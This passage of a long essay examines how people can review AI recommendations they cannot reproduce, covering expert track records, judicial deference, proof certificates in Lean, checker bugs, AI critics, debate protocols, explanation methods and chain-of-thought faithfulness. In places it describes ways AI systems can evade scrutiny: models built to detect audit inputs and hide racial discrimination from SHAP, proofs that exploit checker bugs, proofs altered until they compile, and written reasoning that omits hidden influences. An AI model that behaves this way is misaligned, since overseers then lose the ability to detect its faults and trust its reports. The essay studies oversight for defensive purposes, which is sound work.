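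An expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence, according to Goldman, but she needs some way to check answers that she could not have given herself. Goldman argues that she can do this when a statement that only experts could assess (esoteric) becomes one that novices can check (exoteric). In 2000, only specialists could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some relevant knowledge.

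An AI system's track record is easier to check than that of most human experts. A juror cannot look up how often an expert witness has been right, but a department can store every recommendation and rerun the model on old cases. Computational reliabilism relies on this kind of evidence. However, a recommendation can be scored only if the right answer eventually becomes known. If the department stops the payments and the claimant never appeals, it may never find out whether the £200 was wages. And no later event will show who ought to have received a kidney first.

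### How courts review expert agencies

Courts have less freedom than Goldman's novice, because they cannot pick another expert. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces the American solution to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways. Judges lacked the expertise to judge whether a freight rate made economic sense. In 1913 the Supreme Court held that courts could not review the commission's conclusions in such cases, but could check whether it had enough evidence on the record and had followed adequate procedures.

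The standard of review determines how wrong a decision must be before a court will overturn it. A court may decide a question afresh, or it may defer and intervene only if the decision is clearly unreasonable. Under a 1971 US Supreme Court ruling, judges look at the whole record and ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and avoided a clear error of judgment. A 1983 ruling added that judges should check whether the agency dealt with important aspects of the problem, reasonable alternatives and counterarguments. In the same year, the Court upheld the nuclear regulator's assumption that permanent waste storage would have no significant environmental impact, reasoning that judges should defer when the science is so uncertain.

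For forty years, American courts also deferred to agencies on the meaning of ambiguous statutes. During the deliberations that led to this rule, Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, but Caputo notes that the Court still deferred to an agency's environmental analysis in 2025.

An agency must also defend its decision on the grounds it gave at the time, so a court will normally send the decision back if the stated reason is bad, even if a better one exists. If the official reviewed recommendations this way, she would return the recommendation that cites undeclared earnings the claimant does not have, even though he has lost his entitlement by moving abroad.

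She could also send a case back because the stated reason ignores the possibility of a loan, without first deciding whether the claimant has a job. This is easier than deciding the claim itself in eighteen minutes.

This approach is weak because it checks procedure instead of substance. Caputo says that in the early railway cases, courts could ensure that agencies gave reasons but not that the reasons were good. Officials have also learned to write records that survive review whatever the actual reasoning was. The paperwork is laborious too. Changing a single number in the American standard for fine-particle pollution took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page preamble.

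Language models make the first problem worse. Writing detailed reasons used to take the decision-maker some effort, part of which presumably went into thinking about the case, whereas a model can write them in seconds. Caputo recommends checking every citation against the record and testing the stated factors against the system's behaviour in similar cases, but an official who has just the file could only check the citations.

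Caputo would also change what courts examine. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system, documenting its purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems for quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit can cover many decisions, so Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the complexity of agencies' work, and concedes that the proposal fails if this expectation is wrong.

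Caputo's most ambitious claim is that AI could eventually be easier to review than officials are. When a claims examiner refuses a disability benefit, nobody can verify that her stated reasons are the ones that led her to refuse, and she may not know herself. Researchers can at least study the internal workings of a neural network, which is called interpretability research. If their methods become reliable, they might show that a system considered an alternative that a member of the public proposed, or that its stated reasons were a pretext. Courts could then rely less on procedure.

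Caputo calls this speculative and says that current techniques give only limited insight into large models. Even if they improve, a judge will not read the network herself. On Caputo's account, she would check that specialists had carried out and reviewed a suitable analysis, much as judges now do with scientific evidence. The judge would still gain something, because the specialists would be examining the process itself, which no one can do for the examiner, but she would be relying on another group of experts.

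### Are officials any less opaque?

If officials are as opaque as Caputo says, complaining about opaque machines may seem unfair. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics are applying a double standard. People generally accept a human decision when the decision-maker gives a few sentences of sensible reasons, even though those sentences do not describe the mental process behind the decision and people are often mistaken about their own motives. AI systems can supply reasons of the same kind. Zerilli and colleagues therefore conclude that it is unreasonable to require an account of a system's "architectural innards" when nobody asks for one from a person.

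They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions and do not oppose transparency. They want those explanations to be like the ones people give each other, which describe what the decision-maker believed and was trying to achieve. On this view, an official who would accept "regular undeclared earnings" as an explanation from a colleague has no special reason to reject it from a model.

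Experiments on choice blindness support the claim about human motives. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes one in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to show them the other face and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. According to psychologists whose work Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society, people demand more transparency from algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

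Peters accepts these findings but denies that they make people and machines equally opaque. When a person gives a reason, she commits herself to it. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with just as little, her colleagues will criticise her for inconsistency, so she has an incentive to make experience count from then on. Even if lack of experience was not why she rejected the first applicant, it can become a real reason for her later decisions.

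He finds evidence for this in follow-up experiments. When researchers showed participants the same pairs of faces again, those who had been deceived tended to choose the face they had defended, not the one they had originally picked. In another experiment, researchers misled people about how they had rated a political statement. The resulting change in their attitudes lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for the rating they never made.

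The AI systems Peters discusses have no such mechanism. A second model produces the explanation by approximating the first model's outputs, and the explanation does not affect how the first model works. If the explanation gives a prisoner's age as the reason he is likely to reoffend, but the first model actually used his ethnicity, the explanation will stay false until a person corrects it. A judge who gave the same false reason might start paying attention to age.

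This is a good reply to the claim that human and machine explanations are equally uninformative, but it is less help to the person whose case is under review. If an official refuses a claimant because she dislikes him and writes "undeclared earnings", her later consistency does not help him. It may even make things worse if she then applies that excuse as a rule in later cases. Peters claims only that human reasons are sometimes more transparent than a machine's, and says he knows of no study that has compared how well the two predict later decisions. His contrast also depends on the system being unaffected by its own explanations. A department could change that by testing whether the model's recommendations fit its stated reasons and retraining it when they do not.

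Hill gives a different reply in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, granting that people and machines are equally opaque but arguing that what matters is what the opacity hides. Human thinking evolved slowly, is much the same from person to person, and has been observed for a long time. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and pursue different goals. People will be prejudiced in predictable ways, but a model may find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

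Hill's point matters for review because an official knows a lot about how people make mistakes. If a colleague wrote the recommendation at the end of a long shift, or has a grudge against landlords, she knows which parts to reread. She has no comparable sense of what might cause a model's mistakes, unless someone gives her a list of its known errors.

### Where the comparison with experts breaks down

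Hardwig and Goldman show that a reviewer can have good reason to rely on reasoning she cannot follow, and the courts show that she can sometimes reject a decision without redoing it. Both depend on features of human expertise that an AI system may lack.

Human experts, unlike AI systems, have something to lose. A doctor can lose her licence and a lawyer can be struck off. Ross emphasises that this tells the public whom not to trust, and a regulator could do the same for AI by withdrawing a system's approval. But the threat also gives the doctor a reason to be careful with each patient. Withdrawing a model's approval gives the model no such reason. It can only threaten the company that sells the model or the department that uses it, and neither is looking at the individual claimant's case.

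Human experts also make different mistakes from one another. Suppose 100 officials each decide 500 claims a year, and 2% of claims involve the repayment of a loan. If one official wrongly treats loan repayments as earnings, she will get about ten claims wrong. Her colleagues will decide similar claims correctly, and the discrepancy may alert someone. If all 100 officials approve the recommendations of a model that makes the same mistake, they will get about 1,000 claims wrong, and because their decisions will be consistent, there will be no discrepancy to alert anyone.

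A shared error is easier to correct once someone has found it, because the department can search for every claim with the same feature. It can't search this way for decisions affected by an official's bad mood. But correction on that scale is awkward for courts because, as Caputo points out, cancelling every decision made with a faulty system could leave millions of people without a settled decision, including many whom the fault didn't affect. A court might do better to let the decisions stand and order the agency to fix the fault, unless the system had systematically refused people who were eligible.

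Individual appeals are a poor way to find such a fault. If one in twenty of the 1,000 claimants appeals and wins, the department corrects fifty decisions and leaves 950 wrong ones in place. A reviewer who handles a few of those fifty needs a way to report what the cases have in common.

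## Which results can be checked without repeating the reasoning?

A reviewer who can check an answer herself does not need to judge the honesty or track record of whoever produced it. Checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 2⁶⁷ − 1, a 21-digit number, equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. Finding the two factors had taken him three years of Sundays, according to a well-known story, but anyone in the room could confirm them by long multiplication.

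The two factors are a certificate, which is evidence supplied with a result that lets someone check it with far less work than finding it took. A person can check the factors by multiplying them without learning anything about Cole's method, and the check would be just as good if he had found them by luck.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that answering some of these questions is inherently much harder than checking a certificate. The definition guarantees certificates only for "yes" answers. If a haulage firm asks whether a driver can visit fifty towns in under 1,000 kilometres, a suitable route proves that the answer is yes. Nobody knows a form of proof for "no" answers that is always comparably short.

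The benefits official faces a similar imbalance. A payslip can show that a claimant has a job, but no single document shows that he has none. So a system that recommends stopping payments for undeclared earnings can give her evidence to check, but a system that passes a claim as honest usually cannot.

### A random test of a long calculation

Some results need no extra evidence, because a random test will expose most errors. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published the standard example in 1977. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose a system is given matrices A and B and reports that their product is C. A reviewer can test this claim as follows:

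1. She tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes down a 0 or a 1 for each toss. This list is a random vector, r.
2. She multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result. This gives A(Br) and takes two million multiplications.
3. She multiplies C by r, which takes another million.
4. If the two answers differ, she rejects C. If they agree, C passes the round.

A correct product always passes, because A(Br) equals (AB)r. If C is wrong, then AB − C has at least one nonzero entry d, in some column j. C can pass only if the row containing d, multiplied by r, gives zero. That total is d times the jth coin toss, plus an amount that depends only on the other tosses. Whatever the other tosses were, at most one of the two results of the jth toss makes the total zero, so a wrong product passes with a probability of at most one half.

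A reviewer can check a reported matrix product C by comparing A(Br) with Cr for a vector r of 0s and 1s, but this check can miss an error. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports 51 instead of 50. If r is (1, 1), A(Br) is (41, 93) and Cr is (41, 94), so the reviewer catches the mistake. If r is (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and she misses it, because the column with the error is multiplied by 0. She would catch it with two of the four possible vectors.

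If the reviewer runs the test twenty times with new coin tosses each time, the probability that a wrong product passes every test is at most 1 in 1,048,576. The twenty tests take 60 million multiplications, 6% as many as the original calculation.

The figure of one in a million comes from the coin tosses and holds for every wrong product, even one that an adversary designed to deceive her. She must toss the coins after C is fixed, because a system with access to the vectors in advance could choose a wrong product that passes. The benefits model's error rate, by contrast, comes from past cases, so the official has to ask whether this claimant resembles them.

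### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians argued about checking results without repeating the reasoning long before AI systems wrote proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof reduced the problem to well over a thousand configurations, which a computer took more than a thousand hours to check.

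The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, meaning go through it from beginning to end and see that it works. He concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has changed the meaning of "proof", because part of the argument is an experiment with a machine. He compared appealing to a computer to the practice of an imaginary community of Martian mathematicians, who trust a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought the two were similar even if people have better grounds for trusting computers.

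Paul Teller argued in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying a proof, or reading through it and following each step, is how people check it and not part of what makes it a proof. If he is right, mathematicians can do without surveying when they have another good way to check. Formal proof now gives them one. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. His examples include the four-colour theorem.

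Until recently, the obstacle was the labour of writing such a proof. Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years to formalise. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Certifying 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics, without a paper to explain it. A written version would have been about 60,000 pages long, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann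 Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

In Lean, the author must spell out every step, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The questions are whether the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by it, whether the code compiles, whether the code proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug in the checker.

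Software did most of the checking quickly, leaving four things for people to read. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. Two independent checkers then accepted the whole proof, nanoda in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three, each using dozens of processor threads. Dozens of other people also compiled the code.

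The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in a single line in the proof assistant Lean. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is one half. A computer cannot tell whether a formal statement is the one that people intended. Buzzard gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

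The formal statement is correct only if Lean's definitions of "zeta function" and "real part" are correct. These came from Mathlib, a shared library that experts had already vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how Mathlib contributors wrote the formal statement of the hypothesis, well before anyone had a proof it could be tailored to. Sutherland also confirmed that the submission's 8,322 Mathlib files were identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed a definition.

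A dishonest or unfinished proof could assume what it is supposed to prove. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and this theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of them allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

Someone has to trust the checking programs, which are the kernel, the tool that compares the theorem proved with the theorem wanted, and the sandbox that keeps the code from tampering with the other two. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends these precautions for malicious code, in which it includes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed.

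Reviewers who read only the theorem statements have no more to read when the proof is longer. On 25 November a group at Anthropic posted a second version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Its theorem statements are identical to the original ones, as Rubinstein (2026) notes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, so people who had read those had nothing new to read.

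Mathematicians had established that the result was right before any of them could follow why. Rubinstein's own guide to the proof, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses. The case is a clear counterexample to the sceptic's claim that a reviewer can get grounds for accepting a result only by following the reasoning behind it. Tymoczko could still insist that mathematicians' confidence depends partly on machines having worked properly. That is true, but it also depends on many people having repeated the check on their own machines, which Simon's colleagues could not do. Mathematicians still lack an understanding of the ideas in the proof, and those who want to use the ideas elsewhere have good reason to complain.

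### What a certificate covers

A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign in hundreds of pages, but Lean's kernel will reject a proof that depends on one. On 6 October of the same autumn, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them, none of which had come with Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended.

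A Lean file can also be valid but prove something other than the paper's main theorem. Buzzard, on Xena, counts 290 of OpenAI's results that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem. One manuscript reports a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves a corollary from the paper, which Buzzard considers impressive, but does not prove the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader who saw "checked in Lean" might have assumed so.

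Even when the theorem in Lean matches the written one, the certificate shows only that the theorem is true, not that the written proof is correct. OpenAI's model also produced a written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and a Lean version of it. According to Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system that translates a proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles, so the written argument may be wrong even though the theorem is true. Similarly, a payslip can support the outcome of a benefits decision without showing that the system's reasoning was sound.

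With a certificate, the reviewer doesn't have to read the proof, but somebody still has to read the claim, and that can be a lot of work too. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its definitions were already in Mathlib. Buzzard reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture currently relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. In a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who had carefully checked the hardest ones.

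### Who checks the checker?

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel, the program that checks proofs written in Lean, accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the failure to a missing check in the kernel. More worryingly, a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker for Lean proofs, also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had since fixed. De Moura, who created Lean, and his colleagues repaired the kernel within an hour of the bug report.

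One response is to prove that the checker works. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can never accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the program and its proof, under the supervision of a Lean developer. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so confidence in the proof still depends on that kernel being correct. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also contain a bug, so the developers made a version in a second programming language, reasoning that two compilers are unlikely to share the same fault.

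The proof about con-leche also assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so some assumptions always remain unproved. A reviewer has to read a short statement and rely on assumptions that mathematicians already make elsewhere and on a few programs that rivals can try to break. Having several programs helps because they were written independently. The false disproof depended on two different bugs in two different checkers, and each additional checker makes such a coincidence less likely.

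### When another AI does the checking

Few results outside mathematics and computing come with certificates, and checking a result can even be harder than finding it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. When he gave the problem to an AI system, it ranked the same hypothesis first within two days. Without the team's experiments, that hypothesis would have been one of five plausible ideas. In another case, an AI system proposed three existing drugs for liver scarring, and the researcher Gary Peltz proposed two. It took tests on human liver cells to show that two of the system's drugs worked and neither of Peltz's did.

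When a result has no certificate, a second AI system might look for mistakes. This is promising because an objection can be easy to check even when the original argument is not. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that about eight hours later Vakil added a note saying several people had used AI models to find problems in the draft. A reader who knows where a suspected gap is can examine a page or two instead of the whole draft.

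OpenAI researchers tested this kind of help in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024) by training a model to criticise code that another model had written. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. It also invented problems, though less often when a person worked with it. Programmers can test an alleged bug by running the code. The benefits official could likewise test the objection that the sister's bank labels each payment "loan", but she would have little way to test the objection that the deposits "do not look like wages".

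A critic's failure to find a mistake is weaker evidence. Suppose the benefits model is wrong in 20% of its recommendations, and a critic finds a checkable mistake in 60% of the wrong ones. About 9% of the remaining recommendations are still wrong. If the critic shares most of the model's weaknesses and finds a mistake in only 10% of the wrong ones, that figure is 18%, which is little better for the official than having no critic. When the critic finds no mistake, she can't tell from that result which kind of critic she has.

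### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers and try to expose each other's mistakes. A person who could not have answered the question alone then decides who won. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie.

The main result in "AI Safety via Debate" compares the questions that different judges could settle in theory. A judge who works alone and checks a certificate can settle questions in NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be checked quickly. A judge who watches a debate between perfect players can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

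Two debaters can help a judge check a calculation that is too long for her to repeat. Suppose the calculation takes a million steps and one debater lies about the result. The judge asks that debater what was in the computer's memory at the halfway point. The honest debater then points to the half that contains an error, and they repeat the process on that half. After twenty rounds only one step is in dispute, and the judge checks it herself. This always exposes the lie, because correct steps from a true starting point never lead to a false result. Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one round.

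The theorem assumes that the honest debater can always locate the error. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how this assumption can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose an argument has a hundred steps, exactly one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false, but if she has to pick a step to attack, she has a 99% chance of picking a sound one. The judge can't solve this by rejecting all long arguments, because some true conclusions require them.

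Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns a probability to each smaller claim and does not have to find the flaw. The prover must then choose an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that claim. A prover that has hidden a flaw without knowing where it lies cannot reliably find an estimate to dispute.

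They show that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the answer is stable, meaning that small changes in the estimates do not reverse it. The hundred-step argument is unstable. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being sound, the whole argument has a 37% chance, but raising each estimate to 100% would make the conclusion certain. The guarantee is therefore better suited to conclusions supported by several lines of evidence than to long arguments in which every step has to be sound.

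### Debates with human judges

The experiments with people all predate the current generation of models, and their results are mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people short arguments for and against possible answers to hard reading-comprehension questions and found that the arguments did not help them answer correctly.

Later experiments allowed longer exchanges and got better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue over questions about stories that the judges could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on similar questions in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of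 the time, compared with 60% for people who answered without the story or any help.

The experimental design contributed a lot to these gains. Only the debaters had read the story, so a debater could win by quoting a passage, and the judges could rely on the quotation being genuine. The debaters were, in effect, competing to supply certificates. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran debates with weaker language models as judges, the judges did clearly better with debate than alone on tasks where the text was hidden from them, but results on other tasks were mixed.

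A benefits official normally has the whole file but lacks time or insight. A debate between two AI systems could help her find the decisive page in eighteen minutes, which is close to what the experiments tested. The experiments give much less reason to expect debate to help when both systems have read the same file as she has and disagree about what a pattern of deposits means. A more capable debater may also be better at arguing for the wrong answer, so results from 2023 and 2024 may not hold for the models of late 2026.

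Lean's proof checker ends the regress, but adding more AI systems does not. A third model could judge the debate and a fourth could audit the third, but each would need its own track record before anyone had reason to trust it. Building that record requires cases with a known correct answer, so that someone can score the model's decisions.

### Which decisions leave something to check

Decisions differ greatly in how soon, and how fully, anything can show them to be wrong.

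| What the reviewer has to judge | What would settle it | When she could know | What would remain unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement that cites a document | The document | Before deciding | Whether other documents contradict it |
| A diagnosis of cancer | A biopsy | Usually within days or weeks | Patients the system cleared, who had no biopsy |
| A forecast of reoffending | Only partly, what the person does | Years later, and only if he is free | Whether the stated probability was right |
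| The length of a prison sentence | Nothing | Never | Whether the sentence is just |

A citation is the closest thing in office work to a certificate, because the official can open the cited document. She has to check whether it supports the conclusion as well as whether it exists, because a genuine document may still fail to support the conclusion, like the Lean files that proved the wrong theorem.

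A biopsy costs more and its result takes longer, but it tests the diagnosis by a method that doesn't depend on the AI system. It also gives the hospital a record of how the system's diagnoses turned out, though an incomplete one, because doctors rarely order biopsies for patients whose scans the system clears. If they biopsy only the patients it flags, they will learn about its false alarms but very little about the cancers it misses. Using a safer method to check a random sample of the other patients would help fill that gap.

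Forecasts of reoffending are even harder to check. If a judge detains a man because a system rates him as dangerous, nobody can observe what he would have done if released. If the judge releases him, the authorities may learn of a new arrest, but arrests don't reliably show whether someone has reoffended, because police miss many crimes and arrest some innocent people.

Even knowing for certain whether a person reoffended would barely test a forecast of his risk. Suppose one system gives him a 30% chance of reoffending, another gives him 70%, and he reoffends. The higher forecast fits the outcome better, but if the lower one were right, about three in ten such people would still reoffend. To estimate a rate near 30% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, researchers would need to follow about 320 similar people. That would give them a rate for the group, but they would still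 have to decide whether it was the right group for judging his risk, which is known as the reference-class problem.

A more capable system could not remove this difficulty by attaching better evidence. A certificate works because something available now settles the claim, as the two factors settle Cole's claim and the payslip settles whether a claimant had a job in March. A prediction concerns something that has not happened yet, so nothing in the file can settle it. Cryptographers can produce a certificate that a particular model computed a score of 87 from a particular file. That would reassure an official who suspects that the score was tampered with, but it would not show her whether 87 was the right score.

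No later event can show whether a prison sentence was fair. Two judges who agree on every fact and the exact chance of reoffending may still disagree about whether three years or five is fair. A reviewer can check that the sentence is below the legal maximum, that it rests on the offence the defendant committed, and that similar offenders received similar terms. Within those limits, she has to judge for herself what the defendant deserves.

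## Do the system's explanations help the reviewer?

The benefits official sees a score of 87 and the explanation "regular undeclared earnings". Many systems show reviewers more, because their designers expect reviewers who know why a system made a recommendation to notice when it is wrong. A department could give her a weight for each fact in the file, a statement of what would have changed the result, a model simple enough to read, or several paragraphs of a language model's reasoning. Each can expose some errors but will hide others.

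### Feature weights and counterfactuals

Feature weights divide a score among the facts that went into it. SHAP, a widely used method, does this by adding facts one at a time and recording how the score changes. Suppose the average claim scores 40, and the claimant's score is 70 with only the £200 deposits added, 50 with only his postcode added, and 87 with both. The deposits contribute 30 points if they are added first and 37 if they are added second, so SHAP gives them the average, 33.5. The postcode gets 13.5 by the same calculation, and together they account for the 47-point difference between his score and the average.

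The official would learn from these weights that the postcode mattered, which the three-word explanation left out. She still could not tell whether the deposits are wages, because the model may give a loan repayment the same weight. She also could not tell whether the postcode is standing in for ethnicity.

Most models cannot run with facts missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other people's records. This can create impossible claimants, such as a 19-year-old with forty years of employment. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated by race on real records but switched to a harmless rule when a record looked artificial. SHAP's weights could then hide the discrimination. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns more generally that people can manipulate explanation methods that rely only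 on a system's inputs and outputs.

Outsiders who cannot run a system sometimes train an imitation of it and compute weights for the imitation. The news organisation The Markup built one to audit Amazon's product recommendations, and the weights suggested that the most important factor was whether the product was Amazon's own brand. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) points out that the imitation may differ from the real system and that the weights may misdescribe the imitation.

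A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the result, such as "had income been £200 higher, the claim would have passed". A program finds one by changing the inputs until the result reverses, usually looking for the smallest change that works. If the official reads that the model would not have flagged the claim without the deposits, she knows which fact to investigate. If the deposits turn out to be a loan repayment, the reason for stopping the payments no longer holds.

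Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) argues that such explanations can be true even though they simplify the model. A driver can truthfully say that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch, without explaining how engines work. An explanation goes wrong only when it omits something that affected the result.

This is a fair defence, but the official cannot know what her explanation omits. Usually, any of several changes to a claim would have changed the outcome. The model might also have passed this claim if the claimant had lived two streets away, and an official who reads only about the deposits won't find that out.

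### Rudin's case for interpretable models

A department could avoid these problems by using a model that people can read directly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that no separate explanation can be completely faithful to an opaque model, because a completely faithful explanation could replace the model. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, the user cannot tell which 10% it gets wrong.

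One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simpler model, found that race mattered in the simpler model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She thinks the scores may instead depend on age in a way that the simpler model could not capture.

She also denies that a model usually has to be opaque to be accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, such as age and number of convictions. She describes a rule that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. The rule is about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than 130 pieces of information.

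With a rule this short, an official can spot a mistyped number of offences and work out whether it changed the prediction. She can also be certain that the model did not use a postcode. But she cannot tell from the rule whether the police arrest members of one group more readily than others, which would distort both the records the rule uses and the arrests it predicts.

The usual objection to simpler models is that they are sometimes less accurate, and Rudin's claim about tables does not cover a system that reads claimants' letters. Suppose a complex model gets 10,000 of 100,000 recommendations wrong and reviewers catch a fifth of the errors, leaving 8,000. If a readable model gets 12,000 wrong, reviewers have to catch a third of them to leave the same number. A small loss of accuracy can therefore be worth accepting, but only if reviewers catch many more errors when they can read the model.

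In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use its predictions. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, and some could see how it calculated its predictions. Those who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at knowing when to follow them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing the model's large mistakes about unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them.

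This result weakens the case for giving every official a readable model to help her catch more errors. It weakens Rudin's argument less when applied to system review, because analysts with weeks to study a short rule can spot a bad factor before anyone uses the rule on a claimant.

### Does the written reasoning show what produced the answer?

Language models produce the explanations that are easiest to read. Many models now write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and the answer depends partly on that text. Reviewers may not see all of it, because some products show only a summary by a smaller model, or brief labels such as "analysing" (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, 2026).

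If the official reads the full text, she may catch the model misreading a date or applying last year's earnings threshold. But she will miss any influence that the model left out. A faithful explanation names what in fact produced the output, and researchers can test for this without following the computation:

1. They give the model a set of questions and record its answers.
2. They ask the same questions again with a hint added, such as "a senior colleague thinks these payments should stop".
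3. They pick out the cases in which the model changed its answer to the one the hint suggested.
4. They count how often the written reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

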